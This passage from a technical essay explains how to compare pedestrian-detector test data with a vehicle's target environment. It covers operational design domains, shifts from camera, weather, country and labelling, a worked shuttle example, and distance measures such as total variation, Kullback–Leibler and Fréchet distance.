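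An engineer can go down the list and note under each heading what the data contain and what the streets contain. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu used a similar list to do the data half of this for eight pedestrian datasets published between 2010 and 2020. Three included rain, and none had snow, fog or smoke. Three included night images of pedestrians, but their labels did not record whether the headlights were on low or high beam.

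ISO's main headings don't include the camera, although an annex covers aspects of the vehicle itself. The team therefore needs a second list for the lens, sensor, mounting position and image processing. No list can describe the environment down to the pixel level, so Abrecht and colleagues suggest using the ODD to plan where and when to record. Recording on real roads in varied conditions then captures details that no one thought to specify.

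The ODD describes the conditions the designers planned for. ISO calls the conditions where the vehicle will actually work the target operational domain. BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes these as the conditions the vehicle "may experience during its deployment". ISO is inconsistent about which domain is larger. It describes the target domain as often larger in one paragraph, expects the ODD to be larger in another, and allows for either in a third. Both cases occur. A car designed for clear air will sometimes run into fog, and it then needs a safe way to stop. A car designed for the whole of Europe may only ever drive in Lisbon, in which case its test results from Norwegian winters have little bearing on its safety.

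ISO requires a comparison of the test scenarios with the ODD. A test set can cover the ODD well and still lack something common on the actual route, because the people who wrote the ODD may have forgotten it. The railway images in the previous section covered nearly every pair of ODD labels but contained no fog. So someone has to examine the route itself, using weather records, traffic counts, accident reports and perhaps a few weeks of unlabelled video.

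Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose working in the other direction and deriving the ODD from recordings. They treat each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. Around the i-th point they place a smooth bump, α_i(x), which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into a single score for any situation x:

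α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

A situation belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold was set on held-out recordings so that only a chosen share of similar situations, such as 10%, falls outside the ODD. If a situation known to be unacceptable scores too high, the program narrows the bumps that contribute most to its score.

The method was tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose proper operating range was already known. More than 99% of the situations the method accepted were inside that range. But with the threshold set for 10%, it accepted only 59% of the situations inside the range for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because the recordings contained no situations from large parts of the range.

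The value of this method for measurement relevance depends on where the recordings come from. If a team derives the ODD from the same collection that it tests on, the test data will match the ODD automatically, and the match doesn't show whether either one represents the target streets. Recordings from vehicles already driving the intended route would be a useful check on an ODD written without field data. Even these show only where data are dense, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. The resulting ODD includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and excludes acceptable ones that weren't. The method also needs every condition expressed as a number, which is easier for altitude than for clothing or street furniture.

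### Frequency and appearance

With a long list of differences in hand, a team has to decide what to do about each. Moustafa and colleagues offer a way of sorting them. They describe an image by the conditions o in which it arose (such as "wet road, night"), the class y of what it shows, and the image x itself. The probability of meeting all three together is

p(x, y, o) = p(o) · p(y | o) · p(x | y, o)

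The first term, p(o), is how often the conditions occur. The second, p(y | o), is how often the class occurs in those conditions, for instance how many pedestrians are out on a wet night. The third, p(x | y, o), describes how a pedestrian on a wet night appears in the camera image. Moustafa and colleagues write these terms for a classifier, which gives one answer per image. For a detector, x can be a patch of the image and y can indicate whether the patch contains a pedestrian.

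The expected loss, or risk, of the model f is then

R = Σ_o p(o) Σ_y p(y | o) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(x | y, o) dx

where L is the penalty for answering f(x) when the right answer is y.

Sorting the differences by term is useful because they call for different remedies. If only p(o) or p(y | o) differs between the data and the target environment, the detector will treat each kind of image as it did in the test, so the team can correct the overall score by reweighting the conditions to match the target environment, provided the test data contain enough of each. If p(x | y, o) differs, the detector will receive images unlike any in the test. Reweighting can't show how it will respond to them, so the team needs new images.

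Whether a difference counts as one of appearance or frequency depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. Suppose the test data contain lit high streets at night, but the car will also drive down unlit lanes. If "night" is a single condition, the lanes are a difference in appearance. If the team splits it into "lit night" and "unlit night", they become a difference in frequency, and the list makes it visible that the test data contain no unlit nights. Finer divisions reveal more such gaps, until each stratum holds too few images to measure anything.

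A difference in frequency can also make the model worse. Moustafa and colleagues note that if a condition is rare in the training data, the model has few examples to learn from and its error rate in that condition tends to rise. (Their formula for this divides by p(o), which is imprecise, because a detector can be bad at rain due to rain being rare in its training data, but not due to rain being rare on the road.) Teams usually take training and test images from the same collection. If that collection has too few wet nights, the detector is worse on wet nights, and the test gives them too little weight for anyone to notice.

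### Lens, sensor and image processing

A new camera changes p(x | y, o) for every pedestrian in every condition. In an image 1,280 pixels wide from a lens that covers 65 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away is about 34 pixels high. With a 90-degree lens, the same person is only 22 pixels high, so the detector has less detail to use. A detector that judges distance by apparent size will also place that person at about 78 metres unless it allows for the new lens. Noise reduction, sharpening and compression change the fine texture of the image, which may be one of the hidden features the network depends on.

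In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to isolate the effect of camera geometry. They recorded traffic once and replayed the same scenes through 14 arrangements of four to ten cameras, on vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine. They trained four 3D object detectors on images from one arrangement and tested them on the others. Three of the four lost nearly all their accuracy when tested with a field of view that was not in the training data.

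Training on a mixture of camera arrangements helped only partly. Bader and colleagues trained one detector, BEVFusion, on part of the data from each of six arrangements, without increasing the total amount of data. On three arrangements it had not seen, it scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than versions trained on those arrangements.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for a real car. The detectors were weak even on their own cameras, with average scores between 0.09 and 0.16 out of 1, and relative losses from such a low base are unstable. The simulation also left out lens distortion and sensor noise. A detector that combines several cameras into a three-dimensional picture probably depends more on camera geometry than one that draws boxes on a single image. The experiment does show that changing the cameras can ruin a detector's performance even when the scenes stay the same.

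How much a detector's score falls when the camera changes depends on its design and is hard to predict. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), researchers swapped the camera set-ups of two simulated vehicles. The detectors' scores fell by 19.6% on average, but the score of one detector, BEVFormer, fell by only 7.2%. Yet Bader and colleagues, who did not test BEVFormer, say its type of design may be more sensitive to camera changes. A team that changes its camera therefore has to test its own detector.

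A camera can also change while it stays in place. In the *VALISENS* (2025) project's drives on public roads, the object detector's average precision was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a lens partly covered by a leaf. Software settings also matter. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek (2025) improved image classification significantly by choosing the camera's settings to suit the network instead of a human viewer. An update to the exposure control could therefore shift a detector's results without any change to the hardware, so it belongs on the list.

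### Country and road furniture

In another country, the signs, road markings, bollards and vehicles look different, which again changes p(x | y, o). A detector may mistake an unfamiliar post for a person. It may also miss a person in an unfamiliar setting, because networks use the surroundings as a clue. Abrecht and colleagues cite a network that recognised a monkey correctly but detected a person after someone pasted a guitar onto the picture. Driving on the other side of the road changes where in the image people first appear. If the team treats the kind of crossing or the side of the road as a condition, the same differences change p(o).

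In the best-known experiment, *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), 3D car detectors trained on German data did far worse on American data. The main cause was the size of the cars. The detectors had learned the dimensions of German cars and drew boxes that were too small for American ones. Identifying this mechanism mattered because a simple correction for average car size recovered much of the loss.

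Newer studies have more careful designs, but recent figures for pedestrian detectors are scarce. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combined sign images from many regions. Before testing on a region, it removed that region's own dataset from the training data, along with any pictures of the region in the other datasets. Without the second step, the test would include signs that the model had already seen. On the ordinary test, which held out no region, a standard network recognised 92.6% of the signs, but this is little evidence of how well it would do in a country whose signs it has never seen.

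*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) sets out a similar test for models that combine images and text. The models are trained only on Chinese data and tested on data from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries. A separate test trains them on data from countries that drive on the right and tests them on data from countries that drive on the left. Camera calibration also changes between countries, so any drop in performance would combine the effects of both changes. To separate these effects, a team would have to drive the same car with the same camera in both the training and test countries, which is expensive but not difficult.

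Practitioners run into regional differences. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people from nine organisations, most of them in automotive or other safety-critical work. One interviewee described how an uneven mix of regions in the training data had led to a directional bias in the model's driving.

### Weather and light

Fog reduces the contrast of distant people first. Drops on the windscreen distort the image, and a wet road reflects lights that the network may confuse with objects. In the dark, the sensor collects less light, so the image is noisier or, with a longer exposure, more blurred. Dipped headlights reach a distant pedestrian's legs before the face, so a detector that depends on legs may miss a pedestrian whose legs are hidden by a pram. All of these conditions change p(x | y, o) compared with a clear day. If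 the test set and the target environment both contain rain, they differ mostly in p(o).

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Without further training, they tested the detectors on clear daytime images from the same dataset and on images of fog, rain, snow and darkness from another, ACDC. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 1.

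| Detector | Score on clear days | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.49 | 9% | 21% | 4% | 37% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.53 | 13% | 27% | 9% | 42% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.63 | 10% | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| YOLO11m | 0.64 | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| DETR | 0.19 | 11% | 27% | 1% | 49% |

Every detector performs worst at night. YOLO11m found 55% of the labelled people on clear days and 36% at night, while the share of its detections that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. A team that checked only for false detections would therefore not notice that the detector misses many more people at night.

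Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the loss caused by the change of environment. That is true only if "environment" includes the camera and the country, because BDD100K comes from the United States and ACDC from Switzerland. Averaged over all four object classes, YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than on clear days (0.682). Fog does not help a detector, so ACDC's images must be easier in some other way, and the real effect of fog is probably larger than the table shows. Their measure counts any improvement as a loss of zero, which hides this. Some of the most dramatic figures also come from very few objects, such as YOLO11m's 91% loss on trucks at night, which was measured on 22 trucks.

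The detectors were trained only on images from clear days. A company that plans to drive at night would include night images in its training data, so its detector's performance should drop less. The figures are best read as a warning about conditions that are entirely missing from a team's data.

In tests on a track, Hsu changed the light while keeping the street and the vehicle constant. Each of eleven vehicles approached a test pedestrian at 40 km/h by day, and at night without street lighting, on low beam and on high beam. Hsu recorded whether and when each vehicle gave a collision warning. Results on high beam were similar to those by day, but results on low beam differed greatly. The warning depends on more than the detector, so these tests can't show which component was at fault. They do suggest that "night" is too broad a condition for a list of differences, and that the lack of headlight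 labels in the eight datasets matters.

The experiments give little sign that newer models have made these drops smaller. YOLO11m, from 2024, scores 29% higher for people than Faster R-CNN, from 2015, on clear days and 34% higher at night. The relative loss at night therefore fell only from 37% to 35%. DETR scored low even on clear days, which suggests that the shared training settings didn't suit it, so its result isn't evidence against its type of design. For camera changes, no one has repeated the same experiment over the years, but the near-collapse in 2026 is no improvement. Much larger models trained on very broad collections of images may hold up better, but none of these experiments tested one. A team should assume that the drop remains until it has tested its own detector in the new conditions.

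### People and their behaviour

The number of people on the street belongs to p(y | o). More schoolchildren at four in the afternoon mean more chances to miss one, even if the detector is no worse at finding each one. People's appearance and movement belong to p(x | y, o). Winter coats and umbrellas change a person's outline. In a town where people cross wherever they like, more of them step out from between parked cars, so they first enter the camera's view close up and half hidden.

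Some groups are rare in almost every dataset. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of wheelchair users, since there are usually far fewer of them than people on foot. A dataset that perfectly matched the country's population would still contain too few wheelchair users for a vehicle that drives past a hospital, where they are more common.

Posture may also affect detection. Hsu had the test pedestrian cross from either side, stand facing away and walk away from the car, and some vehicles took longer to respond when the pedestrian was not crossing. A person walking away presents a different profile, with less visible leg movement. But the warning software may also treat someone who is crossing as more urgent, which would produce the same delay even with a perfect detector. A team with access to the detector's boxes could tell which caused the delay by checking when the first correct box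 appears.

### What someone recorded and kept

Every dataset has passed through a series of choices. A driver stays at home in a storm, an engineer saves only clips in which something happens, and an annotator rejects images that are too blurred to label. If s(x, y, o) is the chance that a situation ends up in the dataset, then

p_data(x, y, o) ∝ s(x, y, o) · p(x, y, o)

and selection can distort all three terms. If s is low for a condition but not zero, the team can give the few images it has more weight. If s is zero, there is nothing to weight.

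Gopinath and colleagues report a case where s is close to zero for the events that matter most. One interviewee was responsible for a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets, including crashes. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so the team never receives their data. The interviewee said that a collection of 10,000 crashes could lack the "10% most important crashes, which is 95% of the fatal accidents".

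This is a single account, and the percentages are probably rough, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Recording ten times as many crashes would leave the same gap, because the severity of the crash itself causes it. The dataset would pass ordinary checks for accuracy and completeness, since nothing is wrong with any record in it. Only an outside source, such as police reports, hospital records or roadside cameras, can show what is missing.

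Test images for pedestrian detectors go through a milder version of the same process. A car on the road has to deal with unreadable views, so if annotators discard the worst 2% of images, the test omits some of the moments in which the detector is most likely to fail. The team should record how many images it discarded and why, so that the list of differences can include them.

### Labelling rules and change over time

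Two datasets can show the same street but define "pedestrian" differently. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) explains that datasets name, split and merge categories differently, so a detector can label an object sensibly and still lose points. When its score falls on a new dataset, part of the drop may come from different images and part from different categories.

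The meaning of y in the decomposition has changed, so p(y | o) and p(x | y, o) seem to differ even though the street is the same. In a test, this affects only the score, but in training it also affects the output, because a network trained on labels that leave out seated people may learn to ignore them. KITTI's "don't care" regions, which came up in the label checks in the previous section, have the same effect on a comparison with a dataset that labels everyone. The team should therefore record each dataset's labelling rules beside the rule that the vehicle needs in service, which may match neither.

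Any of the terms can change over time. Abrecht and colleagues list changing seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology as causes. Their example is the electric scooter, which is absent from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally classify its rider as a pedestrian. Software that then expects the rider to move at walking speed will predict the wrong position a second later. Similarly, Hsu notes that a detector trained on an old dataset may miss new vehicle models. A list of differences therefore needs a date and someone to review it after release.

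### The list for a shuttle

An invented example combines these differences. A small driverless shuttle will run between a town's railway station and its hospital, from early morning to midnight, all year except in snow. Its pedestrian detector comes from an earlier project, whose test data was collected by a car driving around the same town, mostly in office hours. The shuttle also has a new camera with a wider lens.

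The engineer first divides the pedestrian appearances by light and road surface.

| | Dry day | Wet day | Dry night | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 70% | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Target environment | 45% | 15% | 30% | 10% |

The table gives shares of pedestrian appearances rather than driving time, because a miss rate is measured per appearance. The shuttle will spend as many hours in the dark as in daylight, but it will pass only two people in the dark for every three by day, so 40% of the appearances will be at night. The table thus combines p(o), which comes from the timetable and weather records, with p(y | o), which comes from counting people along the route.

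The engineer then writes down everything else that differs.

| Difference | In the test data | On the shuttle's route | Term | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conditions | 15% of appearances at night | 40% at night | p(o) and p(y \| o) | Weather records and pedestrian counts |
| Camera | Old camera, 65-degree lens | New camera, 90-degree lens, stronger noise reduction | p(x \| y, o), in all four strata | Labelled images from the new camera |
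| State of the lens | Cleaned every morning | Cleaned once a week | p(x \| y, o) | Images from the end of the week |
| Country and road furniture | Same town, main roads | Same town, plus hospital grounds with bollards | p(x \| y, o) | Recordings on the hospital grounds |
| Light at night | Street lighting throughout | One unlit stretch | p(x \| y, o), or p(o) if "night" is split | A separate stratum for unlit road |
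| People | Few wheelchair users | Many near the hospital entrance | p(x \| y, o) | Extra images of wheelchair users |
| Selection | No recording in heavy rain | Shuttle runs in heavy rain | All three; nothing to reweight | New recordings, or a limit on rain in the ODD |
| Labelling rules | No labels for people on benches | Shuttle must avoid them if they get up | Meaning of y | New labels for the old images |
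| Time | Recorded before scooter hire began | Scooters outside the station | p(y \| o) and p(x \| y, o) | Recent video and a date for review |

The country row is worth keeping even though the town is the same, because it shows that someone considered the question and found the bollards. The people row could also move to a different term, because part of that difference would become a difference in frequency if the engineer made "near the hospital entrance" a separate condition.

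The first row is the easiest to deal with, because the test data contain all four strata. But they may include too few wet nights, which are more than three times as common in the target environment. If the test set holds 2,000 appearances, only 60 are on wet nights, and those may come from a dozen people whom the car passed on two or three evenings.

The camera is a bigger problem. All 2,000 appearances were recorded with the old one, so even with perfect weights, the result would describe the shuttle as it was before the camera changed. A wider lens makes people smaller in the image, darkness makes them noisier, and stronger noise reduction can erase a figure that is both small and noisy. The new camera could therefore make almost no difference by day and a large one on wet nights. A correction measured on a dry afternoon, when recording and labelling are easier, may not hold in other conditions.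 If the budget allows for only a few evenings of recording, the engineer should choose wet ones.

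## Measuring the distance between the test dataset and the target environment

The shuttle engineer's tables list the differences one by one, but they don't show how large the mismatch is overall or whether another month of recording would reduce it. To find out, the engineer needs a measure of distance. Some measures compare how often each condition occurs, and others compare the images.

### What the engineer needs first

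To compare shares, the engineer needs attribute labels for the test data, such as "night" or "wet road", and an estimate of how often each attribute occurs on the route. Public datasets often lack these labels. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds attributes to six driving datasets, but could not add them to test images whose publishers keep the bounding boxes secret for a competition. Those boxes are needed to label each pedestrian, although the weather can be labelled without them.

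*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating the target environment from real operational data. If there are none, the team uses simulation, failing that physical reasoning, and as a last resort expert judgement. The team records which source it used.

The engineer should count combinations of conditions as well as single conditions. Suppose that in each of two datasets, half the appearances are at night and half are on wet roads. In one dataset, the wet-road appearances are split evenly between day and night, and in the other they are all at night. Comparing one attribute at a time would show no difference, even though the second dataset has twice the proportion of appearances on wet roads at night and none on wet roads by day.

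### Coverage: does every combination occur?

A dataset has good coverage if every relevant combination of conditions occurs in it, whatever the proportions. The shuttle's test data cover all four strata of light and road surface, though they are not representative.

Full coverage quickly becomes impossible. With 20 attributes of three values each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore proposed k-projection coverage, which requires only that every combination of values of any k attributes occurs. For k = 2 there are 190 pairs of attributes with nine combinations each, which makes 1,710. For k = 3 there are 30,780. (The paper gives 10,260, apparently because it multiplied by 9 instead of 27.)

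Take three attributes with two values each. They have eight full combinations and twelve pairs of values, and four images are enough to cover all twelve pairs:

| Image | Light | Road | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Clean |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Dirty |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dirty |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Clean |

The 2-projection coverage is 12 out of 12, or 100%. Without image 4 it would be 9 out of 12, or 75%. Even with all four images, the data contain no wet night seen through a dirty lens, which is probably the hardest combination for the detector.

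Sahu and Carlan point out that a single image can satisfy the measure for a critical combination. Cheng and colleagues' version can require more. Experts use their judgement to give each value a weight, and the product of the weights is the number of images needed. For example, a weight of 3 for night and 3 for wet roads requires nine images of wet roads at night.

Experts can also remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) removed about 60% of the combinations for an aircraft system this way. For example, two aircraft far apart in height a few seconds before their closest approach can no longer collide. Stefani and colleagues also warn that full coverage does not guarantee that faults will be found. They take the reason from software testing,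 where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if it corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output. Similarly, a detector that relies on seeing legs to detect people will pass a test on wet nights if the only person in the wet-night images has visible legs.

### Representativeness: are the proportions right?

Let p_k be the share of stratum k in the target environment, q_k its share in the test data, and n the number of test appearances. Four measures are in common use:

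Total variation: TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

Chi-squared: χ² = n Σ (q_k − p_k)² ÷ p_k

Cramér's V: V = √(χ² ÷ n)

Kullback–Leibler divergence: KL = Σ p_k ln(p_k ÷ q_k)

For the shuttle, the strata contribute as follows.

| Stratum | Test data q | Target p | ½ \|p − q\| | (q − p)² ÷ p | p ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.139 | −0.199 |
| Wet day | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
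| Dry night | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.275 |
| Wet night | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.120 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.296 | 0.196 |

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret. It is the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of any group of strata. Here that group is the two night strata, which together make up 40% of one distribution and 15% of the other, so the total variation is 0.25. It ranges from 0, when all shares are identical, to 1, when the distributions have no strata in common.

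The chi-squared test is the traditional way to check whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. With 2,000 appearances, χ² is about 592. If the test data were a random sample of the target environment, χ² would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty, so the chi-squared test clearly rejects that hypothesis. However, for a given mismatch, χ² grows with the sample size. Suppose the shares in the test data matched the target except for half a percentage point too many dry days and half a point too few dry nights. With 2,000 appearances, χ² would be 0.28 and the data would easily pass. With 100,000, χ² would be 13.9 and the data would be clearly rejected, though the mismatch would be just as trivial. The chi-squared test also assumes independent observations, which consecutive video frames are not.

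Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size. It is 0.54 for the shuttle and stays at 0.01 for the trivial mismatch regardless of the number of appearances.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the test data is 0.20 nats, measured with natural logarithms. It weights each log ratio by the stratum's share in the target, so it rises steeply when the test data have few examples of something common on the route. Swapping p and q gives 0.16, so a report has to state the direction. If a condition occurs on the route but not in the test data, the divergence is infinite. Analysts avoid this by giving empty strata a small made-up share, but the result then depends on that share. If unlit road made up 5% of the target and were absent from the test data, it would add 0.54 nats with a made-up share of one in a million, and 0.20 with one in a thousand. Listing the empty strata by name is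 more informative. Total variation has the opposite weakness, since a missing 5% can raise it by at most 0.05, which is easy to overlook.

### What a study of collision avoidance found

Stefani and colleagues applied three of these measures to two neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. The data were 1.97 million rows from simulated encounters, recorded earlier for other purposes. For each input, they chose a target distribution, divided the input's range into bins (100 for most inputs), and compared the data with the target distribution.

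| Input | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.168 |
| Vertical: own climb rate | 64% | 1.55 | 0.236 |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Horizontal: distance | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Horizontal: bearing | 99% | 1.12 | 0.278 |
| Horizontal: relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.556 |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | 100% | 0.044 | 0.020 |
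| Horizontal: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

High coverage does not mean that the data match the target distribution. For relative altitude, the data fill 90% of the bins, but most encounters lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution extends to 2,800 feet on either side. The chi-squared test was useless at this sample size because it rejected the fit even for the vertical network's time to closest approach, which matches its target almost perfectly.

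Stefani and colleagues rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure. For V, the limits are 0.1 and 0.4. Relative altitude fails on divergence but is "good" on V, so they conclude that the two measures capture different aspects and that a team should use both. The contrast is probably an artefact of how they calculated V. For small mismatches, the divergence is about V² ÷ 2, so the divergence of 0.024 for distance implies a V of about 0.22, ten times the printed value. They may have divided χ² by the number of bins minus one as well as by n, which would produce this factor. Their discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom. With the formula they state, all four inputs that fail on divergence would also fail on V.

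The thresholds are guidance from Stefani and colleagues, as the European aviation regulator sets none. The shuttle's data would rate "moderate" by divergence and "fail" by V, so a team could get a better rating by choosing its measure after seeing the results. The choice of target distribution matters even more. Stefani and colleagues set the target distributions by expert judgement and acknowledge that altitude scored poorly partly because the distribution they assumed is broader than that of real encounters.

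### When the target shares are uncertain

The shuttle engineer doesn't know the target shares exactly either. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, published a method in November 2025 that gives an interval for the distance instead of a single number. Applied to the shuttle, with invented counts, it works like this:

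1. The engineer counts pedestrians on the route by stratum. Of 40 people, 18 appear on dry days, 6 on wet days, 12 on dry nights and 4 on wet nights.
2. The engineer writes down what shares seemed likely before the count, called the prior. An old traffic survey suggests 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%.
3. The engineer decides how many observations the prior is worth, as a range because nobody can justify an exact number. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use 5 to 20.
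4. For each end of the range, the engineer combines prior and counts. With prior strength m, prior share y_k, count c_k and a total of N people, the estimated share is (m·y_k + c_k) ÷ (m + N). A strength of 5 gives 46.7%, 15.6%, 28.3% and 9.4%, and a strength of 20 gives 50%, 16.7%, 25% and 8.3%.
5. The engineer calculates the total variation between each estimate and the test data. The results are 0.23 and 0.20, so the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.23.

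If the shares in the engineer's original table are the true ones, the true distance is 0.25, which lies outside the interval because the old survey pulled the estimate towards daytime. More importantly, the interval reflects only the doubt about how far to trust the survey, not the chance error in a count of 40 people. At strength 5, the 95% range for the share of night appearances is about 24% to 52%, so the gap to the test data's 15% could be anything from about 9 to 37 points. It would be safer to draw many possible sets of shares from the combined estimate and calculate the distance for each. The smallest distance can also occur at a strength between the two ends, so it helps to calculate the distance at a few strengths in between.

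In the paper's example, five factors with two values each (weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed) form 32 categories. The test suite has 1,600 scenarios, with hard conditions such as bad weather and night deliberately overrepresented. The total variation is 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.0045 for prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20, and the paper calls the suite highly representative. Such small distances are surprising because the suite was designed to differ from the target environment. The distance roughly doubles when the prior strength doubles, and would be zero if the prior had no weight. This happens only if the target counts have the same proportions as the suite, so the example seems to compare the suite with itself. It illustrates the arithmetic, but 0.0045 is not a guide to typical results.

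The method still improves on a single number, because the team must state where its target shares come from and how much it trusts them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help if the target shares come from the same recordings as the test data.

### Comparing the images themselves

Every measure so far depends on the list of attributes. The shuttle's new camera has no effect on the shares of wet and dry roads, so it adds nothing to the distance. The engineer can detect the change of camera by running images from both cameras through a neural network and comparing the features, which are the lists of numbers that the network calculates for each image before it produces its output. This comparison needs no labels, so a few hours of raw video are enough.

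A common measure is the Fréchet distance, which treats each set of features as a cloud of points with a centre μ and a spread C (a covariance matrix):

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first term grows as the centres move apart, and the second (Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal) grows as the clouds differ more in shape. *Detecting Domain Shift in Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (2024) applies this distance to the tested model's own features to warn that the model may do worse on images from a new source.

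The engineer can also train a classifier to tell test images from images of the target environment. If it does no better than chance on new images, it has found no difference. Classifiers are very good at this task. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a network identified which collection an image came from with over 80% accuracy for 16 of 20 combinations of large image collections.

The classifier may be relying on features unrelated to the scenes. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trained three networks to tell three collections of web images apart. The networks reached 84% to 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. They were then shown 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections, and assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection. Resizing leaves traces in an image,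 and the networks had learned to recognise them. When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped the images by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

Saleknia and Sabokrou regard such traces as a nuisance because they want to compare content. For the shuttle, the traces are valuable because they reflect the new lens, different noise reduction and stronger compression. The attribute table leaves out these differences, and a detector may depend on them.

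How much a measured distance reflects a change in camera or image processing depends on the network that supplies the features. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 networks and found that the features of many encode how an image was taken and processed. With CLIP, which matches images to text, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. An engineer who measures the gap with DINOv2 could therefore conclude that a new camera makes little difference, when the detector may be far more sensitive to it. The detector's own features are the better choice, since its output depends on them. Comparing patches around pedestrians also helps, because road and sky fill most of an image and can hide a change in the appearance of a pedestrian 22 pixels high.

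A feature distance doesn't identify what has changed. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) offers a way to find out by retraining the classifier on images stripped of certain information. For example, a depth map keeps the layout of a scene but discards texture. If a classifier can tell the shuttle's two cameras apart using ordinary images but not depth maps, the difference is probably in texture, which suggests that it comes more from the image processing than from the streets.

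### Do human descriptions fit what the network responds to?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the SAFECOMP conference in 2024, Philippa Ryan and John McDermid of the University of York object to planning tests around a human description of the domain. They argue that people divide the world into road layouts, weather and kinds of road user, while a network receives arrays of numbers. The network may therefore cope with conditions that are hard for a person, such as fog, and fail on a scene that looks ordinary to a person. In one photograph they show, a detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. If they are right, a test set could match the target on every attribute people use to describe it, yet miss differences that affect the network, and the match would create false confidence. They propose investigating the trained network to find the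 domain in which it works, and using the gaps to plan safety measures and monitors.

The objection is serious. The camera traces support it better than street art does, because people can easily describe street art and add it to a list, but few would think to list a resizing method.

The best argument for keeping the human description is that the team needs it for tasks for which the network's features can't be used. Weather services record how often it rains in a town, but nobody publishes how often a given pattern of neuron activity occurs there. An operator can follow an instruction to keep a shuttle off the road in snow, but not one stated in terms of the network's features. Ryan and McDermid partly concede this. They are unsure how feasible their proposal is, and they expect that someone will have to translate the network's representation back into real-world terms before safety engineers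 can use it. Cheng and colleagues had already noted that developers can't enforce what a single neuron means and can only study it afterwards.

The team can also test whether its description suits the network. If the detector's miss rate differs clearly between strata and varies little within them, the strata capture something that affects the network. If failures cluster inside a stratum, as they do when a detector depends on seeing legs, the team finds the cause and adds it to the table. These checks don't show that the table is complete, so it makes sense to use the table to compare proportions and a feature distance to detect what the table lacks.

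### Why a distance is not a failure rate

The size of the distance that sets off an alarm is not a reliable measure of the danger. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tests an image classifier on small pictures with various artificial corruptions. Between two of the corrupted test sets, the Fréchet distance to the original data barely changed, from 223.36 to 224.04, while accuracy fell from 61% to 47%. *The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), which is about text, makes the general point that a large change in features may also do no harm. For example, a detector that ignores colour will cope with a camera that shifts every colour.

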